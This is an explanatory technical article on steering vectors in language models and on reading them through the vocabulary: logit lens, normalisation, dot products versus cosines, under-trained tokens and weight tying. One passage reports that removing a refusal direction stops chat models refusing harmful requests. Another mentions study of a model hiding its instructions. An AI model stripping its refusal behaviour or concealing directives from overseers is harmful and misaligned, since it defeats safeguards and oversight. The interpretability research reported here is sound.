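# Embedding-space geometry and the reliability of steering vectors read through the vocabulary

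## What are steering vectors, and how are they read or written as tokens?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, in order to change what it writes. With the same weights and prompt, the right vector can make a model refuse a harmless request, or answer with the opposite of a word instead of its definition. Steering takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but the vector is hard to interpret because it consists of a few thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers therefore often translate it into words by scoring every entry in the model's vocabulary against the vector and reading the highest-scoring entries. Some also build vectors out of words. Both methods depend on the geometry of the space in which a model stores its vocabulary, which is messier than a list of ten plausible words suggests.

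### From a token to a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict one token at a time. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", which should be followed by "France". The model processes the last token of that prompt, "of", as follows.

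The model looks the token up in its embedding matrix, $W_E$, a table with one vector for each of roughly 256,000 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B each of these vectors has 2,304 entries. The vector for "of" is the same wherever the word appears, so at this point it carries no trace of Paris. It becomes the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to:

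$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{layer}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, which is how something about Paris reaches the position of "of". A feedforward network then processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes that the attention heads and feedforward network add their outputs to the state. The final state is the original embedding plus everything the layers contributed, and a layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

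After the last layer $L$, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. In most current models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, holds another vector $u_t$ for every token $t$. The dot product of $u_t$ with the normalised state is that token's score, or logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

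$$z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. On Billa's geography prompts, the right answer ranked first about 60 per cent of the time.

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$. It grows when the vectors point the same way, and also when either of them gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

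$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (orthogonal) to −1 (opposite). The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a cosine similarity of 0.96. Doubling the first vector doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine similarity. Logits are dot products, so a token with a long unembedding vector can have a high logit even if its direction isn't especially close to the state's.

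### Adding a direction

Since the layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, an experimenter can add something too. The commonest recipe takes two sets of prompts, $P$ with some property and $N$ without it, and subtracts one average activation from the other. The result is the difference-in-means direction at layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

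Steering then means replacing the state at that layer with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The recipe gives a different vector at every layer and token position, and the experimenter has to pick one. Where no matched contrast exists, a common shortcut, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes, is to subtract the average over the whole dataset.

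The formula does not isolate the property the experimenter had in mind. If every polite prompt is longer than every rude one, the vector contains length as well as politeness. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on choosing the contrast automatically, treats this as a central problem of the method and lists syntax, shared words and answer format among the other common confounds.

A refusal direction is a common kind of steering vector, typically computed as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding this direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, while removing it from their activations stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The claim that there is a single direction now looks too strong, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026)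 computed directions for eleven sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct.

A function vector represents a task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples of a task, such as hot → cold, and summed the average outputs of a few attention heads to get the vector. Adding it to the residual stream on prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent.

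Experimenters can also train a steering vector while keeping the model's weights frozen. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector per layer. In many cases, the steered model was nearly as accurate as a fully retrained one.

### Reading a direction as tokens

The usual tool for reading vectors as tokens is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The output is a ranking of tokens, which is roughly an early prediction. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa found that the right answer never ranked first in layers 0 to 15, and that correct answers emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24.

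The lens was originally applied to activations, which are states the model produces as it runs. A steering vector is usually a difference between states or a learned offset, and it doesn't appear by itself in the residual stream during an ordinary run. Researchers apply the lens to it anyway. Scoring every token against a direction in this way is called vocabulary projection.

A well-known token list comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to take the safe option in a variety of invented scenarios, without ever labelling which option was safe. The fine-tuning touched one layer only, layer 22, through a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter turned out to add nearly the same direction whatever the text, so Wang and colleagues averaged its contributions into a single steering vector and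 projected that onto the vocabulary. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the top ten tokens:

| Rank | Token | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 降低 | reduce, lower (Chinese) | 0.08 |
| 2 | ಕಡಿಮೆ | less, low (Kannada) | 0.08 |
| 3 | जद | if, when (Hindi) | 0.08 |
| 4 | lowering | | 0.07 |
| 5 | 減少 | reduction, decrease (Japanese/Chinese) | 0.07 |
| 6 | cautious | | 0.07 |
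| 7 | reductions | | 0.07 |
| 8 | пони | lowering, reduction (Russian) | 0.07 |
| 9 | cautions | | 0.07 |
| 10 | clarinet | | 0.07 |

This is an impressive result for a vector that came from training on unlabelled choices, but the tokens need a somewhat generous reading. Only two of the ten name caution. Six are about lowering things, and the reader has to assume that risk is what is being lowered. The Russian token is the beginning of the word for "lowering", but it is also the complete Russian word for "pony". Another token means "clarinet", and its score is within 0.01 of the highest.

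The same paper also includes a list of top tokens with no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues trained another adapter on distances and compass bearings between an unnamed city and other places, and at the layer they chose, the model could then identify the city as Tokyo with some success. Yet the top tokens for the direction they extracted from that adapter include "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer". The list's scores run from 0.059 to 0.072, much like those of the safety vector, so a reader can't tell from the scores which list is meaningful.

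Readings also change with depth. Sinii and colleagues took the fifty tokens closest to each of their trained vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a language model sort them into themes. The themes were programming terms and proper names at layer 2, words such as "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. They call the vectors highly interpretable, which is a natural reading of the results at layers 17 and 30. But the programming terms at layer 2 surprised them, and they came up with their explanation, that code resembles formal mathematics, only afterward. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) projected vectors tied to a model's hiding of its instructions onto the vocabulary. The top tokens were about system prompts and strict obedience from roughly layer 30 onward, and were not coherent before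 that.

These papers use "logit lens" for several slightly different calculations, which can rank the same tokens in different orders. Sinii and colleagues ranked tokens by cosine similarity, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix directly, and Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, applied the final normalisation first.

### Writing a direction from tokens

Reading a steering vector means scoring tokens against a direction that already exists, while writing one means building the direction from token vectors, for instance by subtracting the vector for "sad" from the vector for "happy". The idea predates transformers. Ferrando and colleagues trace it to 2013 work on word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gave a result close to the vector for "Paris".

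*LocUS* (2026) uses the unembedding vectors of about 140 words to define a subspace for a property. It chooses the words that best distinguish text with the property from text without it.

Todd and colleagues projected each function vector onto the vocabulary, kept the top 100 tokens with their probabilities, and searched for a new vector that would reproduce that distribution. The new vectors matched the distributions almost perfectly but were less effective. The original antonym vector produced correct antonyms 48.2 per cent of the time, and the new one 4.8 per cent. For capitalising words, accuracy fell from 70.5 to 5.7 per cent. Accuracy held up best for naming a country's capital, where it fell from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent and the top tokens were themselves capital cities. The top 100 tokens therefore do not contain what makes most of these vectors work.

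### Three claims behind one list

Someone who shows the safety list and says that the vector "means caution" may be making any of three claims.

- The logit claim: the direction directly raises the logits of the listed tokens.
- The behaviour claim: steering with the direction will make the model act as the tokens suggest, here by choosing safe options.
- The concept claim: the direction represents what the tokens name, so that it turns up wherever caution is at issue, whatever the wording or language.

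Papers slide between them easily, and the evidence is different for each.

The logit claim is close to true by construction, because the projection uses the model's own output matrix. A vector added just before the final normalisation will raise the logits of the tokens at the top of its list, apart from any changes the normalisation makes. This effect follows the direct path to the output, which bypasses all later layers. But experimenters often add vectors much earlier, and every later layer then processes the altered stream and adds its own response. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their interpretation, since later computation may modify the signal before it reaches the output.

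Whether vocabulary readouts predict the effects of steering has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments so far disagree. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, Billa found that the logit lens's accuracy on a concept strongly predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a target answer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). Nadaf, working with function vectors in six models, found vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy even though they projected to incoherent tokens. The disagreement is partly due to different set-ups. Billa's factual concepts responded to steering only in late layers, where little computation remains, whereas Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, with more than twenty layers remaining.

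Even successful steering is weak evidence that a vector represents a concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and synonym, from prompts in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, though the format should hardly matter if a function vector represented the relation itself. On the query "salty", the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

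Opiełka and colleagues then selected attention heads whose outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format, and summed those outputs instead. These "concept vectors" raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. They shared almost no heads with the function vectors and generally steered less strongly than those vectors when the format matched. Within the same model, the direction that best drives a behaviour can therefore differ from the one that most stably represents the concept.

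## What does a direction's list of top tokens measure?

Vocabulary projection ranks tokens by how much a direction would raise their logits if it passed directly from the residual stream to the output. A steering vector rarely affects the output this directly, because later layers respond to it, the final normalisation rescales it along with the rest of the stream, and the softmax produces probabilities that also depend on the logits the model would have produced without steering. The ranking also depends on whether it is computed with dot products or cosine similarities.

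### The direct path and the path through later layers

Suppose an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ after layer $\ell$. Once the later layers have responded, the final state has moved by

$$\Delta h_L = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left[\mathrm{layer}_k(h'_{k-1}) - \mathrm{layer}_k(h_{k-1})\right]$$

where $h'$ is the steered stream and $h$ the unsteered one. The term $\alpha v$ is the direct path: the residual stream carries the vector to the end unchanged. The sum is the indirect path, made up of the later layers' responses. Vocabulary projection uses only $v$ and the output end of the model, so it can describe only the direct path. At the last layer the sum is empty and the projection is exact apart from the normalisation. For a vector added after layer 2 of a 32-layer model, the sum has 29 terms.

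Those terms can do more than add noise. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores attention heads by their direct path, ranks the sources of error by how badly they affect early heads. Rescaling by the final normalisation is the mildest. Later attention heads are worse because they can amplify or cancel a contribution, so the direct-path score may have the wrong sign. Feedforward networks are the worst because a contribution may point toward the answer only after a later network has transformed it, and no linear readout of the earlier layer can detect that.

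An attention head uses its query and key matrices to decide which positions to read, and its value and output matrices to decide what to copy from them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that refusal steering works mainly through the copying. Freezing all attention scores during steering reduced performance by only 8.83 per cent across three model families. With the scores frozen, a head in effect passes on a transformed copy of the steering vector $v$. The paper also found interpretable concepts in these transformed copies, even in cases where $v$ itself had none. A vector with a meaningless token list may therefore have a readable effect a few layers later.

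The best evidence on how the direct path weakens with depth comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained vectors on mathematics problems, as in the earlier work on bias-only adaptation, but one layer at a time, for every layer of two models. For the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the projection's top token was "To". Across 1,000 problems, the vector's largest increases in next-token probability were also for "To". Without the vector, starting the model's answer with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the projection's top tokens were variants of "Step" and "final", and the vector mainly promoted "Step".

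Even in this favourable case, the list ranks tokens by change in logit, not by change in probability. A logit boost multiplies a token's odds. A boost of 2 multiplies them by about 7.4, which takes one token from 20 to 65 per cent but another from 0.001 to only 0.007 per cent. The Qwen vector was added at every position, but it raised the probability of "To" mainly at the first generated token, because "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution ("To find the area...") but an unlikely next word at most points in the middle of one.

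One layer earlier, the direct path accounts for only part of the vector's effect. The vector for the penultimate layer raised Qwen's average accuracy from 14.3 to 36.9 per cent, compared with 29.4 for the last-layer vector. When Sinii and colleagues inserted the penultimate-layer vector after the final block instead of before it, leaving only the direct path, its effect was comparable to that of the last-layer vector. The rest of the gain depended on the final block, mostly on its feedforward network. The vector also promoted tokens that suited the feedforward route, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and the markers that begin Python comments.

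The effect of a vector added near the start of the model also varies from token to token. In Qwen, the layer-0 vector caused an almost uniform shift at layer 1, where the shifts for individual tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their mean. This figure fell to 0.31 by layer 25 and recovered only to 0.57 at the last layer. A single list of top tokens can't describe changes that differ this much between contexts. On average, though, vectors from all the layers before the last moved the final state in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 between them. The last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. The last-layer projection doesn't show how the earlier vectors come to have similar effects. Corrected lenses are meant to estimate what an earlier vector becomes by the last layer.

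### How the final normalisation changes a push

The direct path still has to pass through the final normalisation, which in most current models is RMSNorm. Write $\mathrm{rms}(x) = \|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for the root mean square of a vector's $d$ entries, $g$ for the learned factors, or gains, that multiply the coordinates, and $h$ for the unsteered final state. On the direct path, the steered logits are

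$$z(\alpha) = W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,\frac{h + \alpha v}{\mathrm{rms}(h + \alpha v)}$$

which splits into two parts:

$$z(\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(h)}{\mathrm{rms}(h+\alpha v)}\, z(0) + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{rms}(h+\alpha v)}\, W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,v$$

The steered logits are the rescaled old logits plus a rescaled projection of $v$. A token list ranks tokens only by the projection of $v$. This ranking would match the order of the logit changes if the old logits did not change, but normalisation usually shrinks them, which lowers large logits more than small ones.

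For a very strong push, the old logits fade to nothing and $z(\alpha)$ approaches $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,v/\mathrm{rms}(v)$. This is exactly the vocabulary projection of $v$, so the model's ranking of next tokens matches the list. For a weak push, the change in the logits is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\, W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(v - h\,\frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|^2}\right)$$

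The bracket removes the part of $v$ that points along $h$, because that part changes only the state's length, which the normalisation divides out. The rest depends on $h$, so the tokens that gain most can differ between prompts.

Adding a direction can lower the logit of the token at the top of its list, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let all the normalization gains be 1, $h = (4, 3)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, and take a token A with unembedding vector (1, 1) and a token B with (0.5, −0.5). Projecting $v$ onto the vocabulary gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5, so A is first in the list. Before steering, A's logit is 1.98 and B's is 0.14. Adding $v$ once lowers A's logit to 1.94 and raises B's to 0.24. Adding any positive multiple of $v$ lowers A's logit, but A stays ahead of B, and at extreme strength their logits approach 1.41 and 0.71.

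Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, derived the strong-push limit and compared it with real steering in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The direction came from a linear classifier that separated the model's states before refusals from those before wrong answers. Its top tokens were spellings of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei added the direction once, after the last layer, on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Without steering, 10 per cent of answers began with a typical refusal opening. The share rose to 50 per cent when the push was about 0.3 times as long as the state, 97 per cent at 0.9 times and 100 per cent at 1.8 times. As the push grew, the first token came closer to what the projection predicted.

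Kazei describes a push as adding approximately the projection scores to the logits. This omits the shrinking of the old logits, which isn't always negligible. States before refusals already had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with the direction. At that similarity, the formula above implies that a push of 0.3 times the state's length shrinks the old logits by about 13 per cent. For wrong answers, where the similarity was 0.10, the same push shrinks them by about 7 per cent.

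The strong-push argument fails for vectors added earlier in the model. Later layers then process a state unlike any in training, and a larger $\alpha$ need not bring the output closer to the projection. The length of the residual stream also varies considerably with depth, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength of its vectors as a fraction of the current state's length. If the stream gets longer after the injection, a vector that was large when added makes up only a small part of the final state, and its direct effect follows the weak-push formula, which depends on the current state.

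Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $b$ is a learned bias, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean deletes any part of $v$ that is the same in every coordinate, so that part has no direct effect. The bias adds $W_U b$ to the logits whatever the steering vector is. This term cancels when a researcher subtracts unsteered from steered logits. It doesn't cancel when a script passes $v$ through the full LayerNorm and lists the top tokens, so part of that list is the same for every direction.

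Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from treating the normalisation as a fixed rescaling. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the usual projection of the head's output with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they removed that output from the final state. The average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66). They then fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, which slightly reduced its prediction accuracy, and the error fell to zero.

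That figure concerns the raw logit of one token, so it doesn't mean that half of a typical token list is wrong. Some of the error may be a shift that all tokens share, which would not change their ranking. An earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), made a similar comparison for three neurons in a late feedforward network and found that the projection differed from the measured direct effect only in magnitude. So the order of the tokens can be fairly accurate late in a model even when the scores have the wrong magnitude.

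### Dot products, cosines and a freedom in the softmax

The scores so far have been dot products, because the model computes logits that way. Some papers instead use cosine similarity because it compares directions and ignores lengths, but it depends on something that has no effect on the model's output.

Take any vector $c$ and add it to every row of the unembedding matrix, so that each $u_t$ becomes $u_t + c$. If $n$ is the normalised final state, every logit changes by the same amount, $c \cdot n$. The softmax depends only on differences between logits:

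$$\frac{e^{z_t + c \cdot n}}{\sum_s e^{z_s + c \cdot n}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The altered model therefore gives every token the same probability as before, on every prompt. The dot-product ranking for a direction $v$ also stays the same, because every score changes by the same amount, $c \cdot v$. Cosine similarities do change, because they depend on each row's length and direction, which are measured from an origin that the model's predictions don't determine.

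Consider $v = (1, 0.2)$, with token A at (1, 0) and token B at (3, 3), and then add (−2, −2) to both tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with $v$, original rows | 1.0 | 3.6 | B |
| Cosine similarity, original rows | 0.98 | 0.83 | A |
| Dot product with $v$, shifted rows | −1.4 | 1.2 | B |
| Cosine similarity, shifted rows | −0.61 | 0.83 | B |

The gap between the dot products is 2.6 in both versions of the model, so pushing along $v$ favours B over A equally in each. Cosine similarity ranks A first in one version and B first in the other, even though the versions can't be distinguished by their outputs. Subtracting the average row from every row before taking cosines would standardise the comparison, but the choice to subtract the average is only a convention. Cosines also change with the choice of coordinates for the residual stream, which matters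 when researchers compare embedding and unembedding vectors.

Published token lists use several different scores:

| Study | Score for token $t$ | Includes the gain $g$ | Affected by row length | Changed by a shift of all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues, bias-only adaptation | $\cos(u_t, v)$ | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | $u_t \cdot v$ | No | Yes | No |
| Xenos and colleagues; Kazei | $u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(v)$ | Yes | Yes | No |

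The score that includes the normalisation is the right one for the logit claim, which is about what $v$ does to the logits on the direct path. Leaving out the gain amounts to assuming that all coordinates count equally at the output. In the bias-only paper, Sinii and colleagues interpret a large cosine as meaning that the vector pushes the state toward the token. This is true geometrically, but the logit of a token with a smaller cosine and a longer row can increase more.

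Row normalisation has reasonable uses. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, rank whole phrases such as "black hole" alongside single tokens. A phrase has no row in the unembedding matrix, and the vector they construct for it has no meaningful length, so they compare phrases and tokens by direction alone. They find candidate phrases with the ordinary ranking, which keeps the row lengths.

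A cosine is at least easy to compare with chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. But the model has 128,256 tokens, and the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07, so even a random vector has a top token that scores well above the typical one. The 0.37 for "To" in Qwen is far above that baseline, while the best match for Llama's last-layer vector, 0.12, exceeds it by much less. Real token vectors aren't randomly scattered, so the true baseline will be different, and projecting random vectors of the same length through the actual matrix would be a better check.

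### Why odd strings reach the top

Token lists often contain fragments of code or words with no visible connection to the behaviour, partly because rows differ in length. In a dot-product ranking, a row of length 2 with a cosine of 0.05 ranks above a row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.08. Tokens with long rows therefore tend to appear at one end or the other of many dot-product lists. Cosine ranking removes this advantage, but it gives a very short row the same weight as a long one, even though the short row can hardly affect any logit.

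Another part of the reason is that some tokens hardly occur in the training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from different text, so it can include usernames and leftovers from web pages that rarely or never appear in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) identifies candidates for these under-trained tokens by their position in the embedding and unembedding matrices. It then prompts each model to repeat the candidates, and confirms a token if the model never gives it a probability of even 1 per cent. Typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary failed this test. In Gemma 2B, 3,161 of the 256,000 tokens were confirmed, far more than the ten places in a list of top tokens.

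These tokens end up close together in the unembedding matrix because of how training updates it. With the usual loss, each step of gradient descent changes a token's row by

$$\Delta u_t = -\eta\,(p_t - y_t)\,n$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_t$ is the token's predicted probability, and $y_t$ is 1 if the token is the correct next one and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, $y_t$ is always 0, and every update pushes its row away from the current state $n$. All such tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their rows come to share a direction. Land and Bartolo point out that this lets the model give all of them strongly negative logits at once.

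It also means that under-trained tokens tend to rise and fall together in a projection. A steering vector that points partly against the model's typical final state will score positively with the whole group, and some of these tokens may reach the top of the list. Their logits do rise on the direct path, but from a very low starting point. A token that is 20 logits behind the leading token and gains 3 on it is still about 24 million times less probable, so the list would be useless for predicting what the model will write, even though it is correct about the logits.

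The effect extends beyond the rarest tokens. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token occurred in the public training data of OLMo v1.7 7B, an open model. Their measures of a row's position followed the counts over ten orders of magnitude. A direction that lines up with this pattern will sort the vocabulary partly by frequency, whatever else it represents.

A particular odd string is harder to diagnose. Xenos and colleagues projected several steering vectors for surprise from layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The top tokens for a method called Angular Steering were "MENAFN", the name of a news service, followed by "tears" and "Tears". The ordinary difference-in-means direction gave "wow", "trembling" and "prelude". Their own method, which removes variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, gave "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly". All three lists come from the same unembedding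 matrix, so the matrix alone can't explain "MENAFN", and something in the Angular Steering direction must raise its score. Xenos and colleagues caution that their lists don't directly measure how token probabilities change during generation.

In the bias-only paper, Sinii and colleagues found code-like tokens at layer 2, including "ComponentFixture" (the name of a testing tool for web programmers), ".SQL" and "@a". There are at least three possible explanations. First, the vector may draw on a resemblance between code and mathematics, as the paper suggests. Second, ranking by cosine could have promoted tokens with short or poorly trained rows. Third, the 29 later layers could have turned the vector into something else. Ranking the same vector by dot product, with the gain included and under-trained tokens marked, would test the second explanation. Testing the third requires measuring how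 the vector changes the final state.

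## What does weight tying change about reading and writing token directions?

Weight tying means using one table as both the embedding and unembedding matrix, so the model uses the same vector to represent a token as input and to score it as a prediction. This affects vocabulary projection because the residual stream starts as an input vector, and the projection compares it with output vectors. Tying also affects building steering vectors from tokens, since an untied model has two vectors for each token instead of one.

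*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended tying for recurrent networks. Tied models predicted text better, and tying shrank translation models to less than half their size without hurting their performance. The practice carried over to transformers, where its benefits are less clear. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) found that separate embedding tables gave multilingual transformers more flexibility. The gain from untying alone was small. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) quotes an average benchmark score of 62.7 for Chung's untied model and 62.3 for the tied one.

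The main reason to tie today is size. Gemma-2-2B's table holds about 590 million numbers, more than a fifth of the model, and a second table would add as many again. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has a smaller vocabulary, the second table accounts for less than 5 per cent of the parameters. Lopardo and colleagues and Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, between them list these choices:

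| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma, Gemma 3 | |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 at larger sizes |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B (July 2024), OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Others | GPT-2, SmolLM2 | Pythia, DeepSeek-V3 |

Much interpretability work therefore uses tied models: Billa studied Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues studied Gemma 3 12B, and Kazei studied Qwen3-1.7B. Sinii and colleagues found code-like tokens at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but tying can't explain them because that model is untied.

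### What a shared table learns

A tied table is used for both input and output, but it may end up better suited to one of them. To find out which, Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied and untied releases of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Separate training runs produce unrelated coordinates, so the raw cosine similarities between the tied table and the untied ones are close to zero. The researchers therefore fitted a map from one table to another and measured the average cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the second table. They tried a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, and an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and shear. They repeated the comparison with GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which isn't.

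| Tables compared | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo: untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo tied | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo tied | 0.376 | 0.507 |

Some of each score comes from the fitting. For two unrelated random tables of OLMo's size, roughly 50,000 rows of 2,048 entries, a least-squares map would reach an average cosine of about $\sqrt{2048/50000} \approx 0.20$. So 0.525 reflects less similarity than it suggests, but the gap between 0.719 and 0.525 is still large. Nearest neighbours, which need no fitted map, show the same pattern. A token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied OLMo table overlapped by 73 per cent with those in the untied output table and by 50 per cent with those in the input table. For Qwen3-4B (tied) against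 Qwen3-8B (untied), the figures were 71 and 37 per cent. The difference was slight for GPT-Neo and Pythia, at 41 and 37 per cent.

The likely cause is that the output side gives a stronger training signal. The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so every row gets an output-side update at every position. Only the rows of tokens that occur in the text get an input-side update, and its gradient first has to pass back through all the layers. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and found that the output side supplied about 70 per cent of the total gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps.

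A second run multiplied the input-side gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, the table's similarity to the untied input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both shifts are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small, and one run per setting can't show how much these figures vary by chance. Rescaling did not improve the model's performance. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got slightly worse (35.7 to 36.6), and benchmark results were mixed. The released models also differ in more than tying. The OLMo pair were trained on different versions of the data, and the Qwen3 pair differ in size. The output bias is credible because it appears in three model families, but the evidence for its cause is weaker.

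### Why early readings of a tied model echo the input

Before the first layer, the residual stream at a position holding token $t$ is simply that token's input vector $e_t$. Apply the logit lens there, leaving aside the gains and the common scale factor from the normalisation. Token $s$ then gets the score

$$\text{tied: } e_s \cdot e_t \qquad\qquad \text{untied: } u_s \cdot e_t$$

In a tied model, reading token $t$'s embedding $e_t$ through the vocabulary gives $t$ itself a score of $\|e_t\|^2$. Another token $s$ scores higher only if $\|e_s\|\cos(e_s, e_t) > \|e_t\|$. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, $e_s$ would have to be more than twice as long as $e_t$. The input token therefore usually ranks first, followed by its close neighbours. Positive normalization gains weight the coordinates unequally, but the same argument holds for the weighted dot product.

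Those neighbours are mostly spelling variants. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input tables of six models, tied and untied. For "run", the closest entries were versions with a capital letter, a leading space or a leading full stop, and did not include "running" or "runner". An early reading of a tied model at the word "run" should produce a similar list.

A tied model also can't predict the next word from its embeddings alone, because $e_s \cdot e_t = e_t \cdot e_s$. "Francisco" often follows "San", but "San" rarely follows "Francisco", and the dot product is the same for both orders. The layers have to supply the asymmetry and cancel the echo. An untied model doesn't have this constraint. If the direct path had to predict the next token alone, training would push $u_s \cdot e_t$ towards $\log P(s \mid t)$ plus a constant, and the lens would list the words that tend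 to follow $t$. In practice the layers share that work, so the list may only partly resemble next-word statistics.

One alignment result supports this contrast. An untied model's input and output tables belong to the same residual stream, so the raw cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors is meaningful. It averages 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so on average the two vectors hardly point in the same direction. In a tied model, the similarity is 1 by definition.

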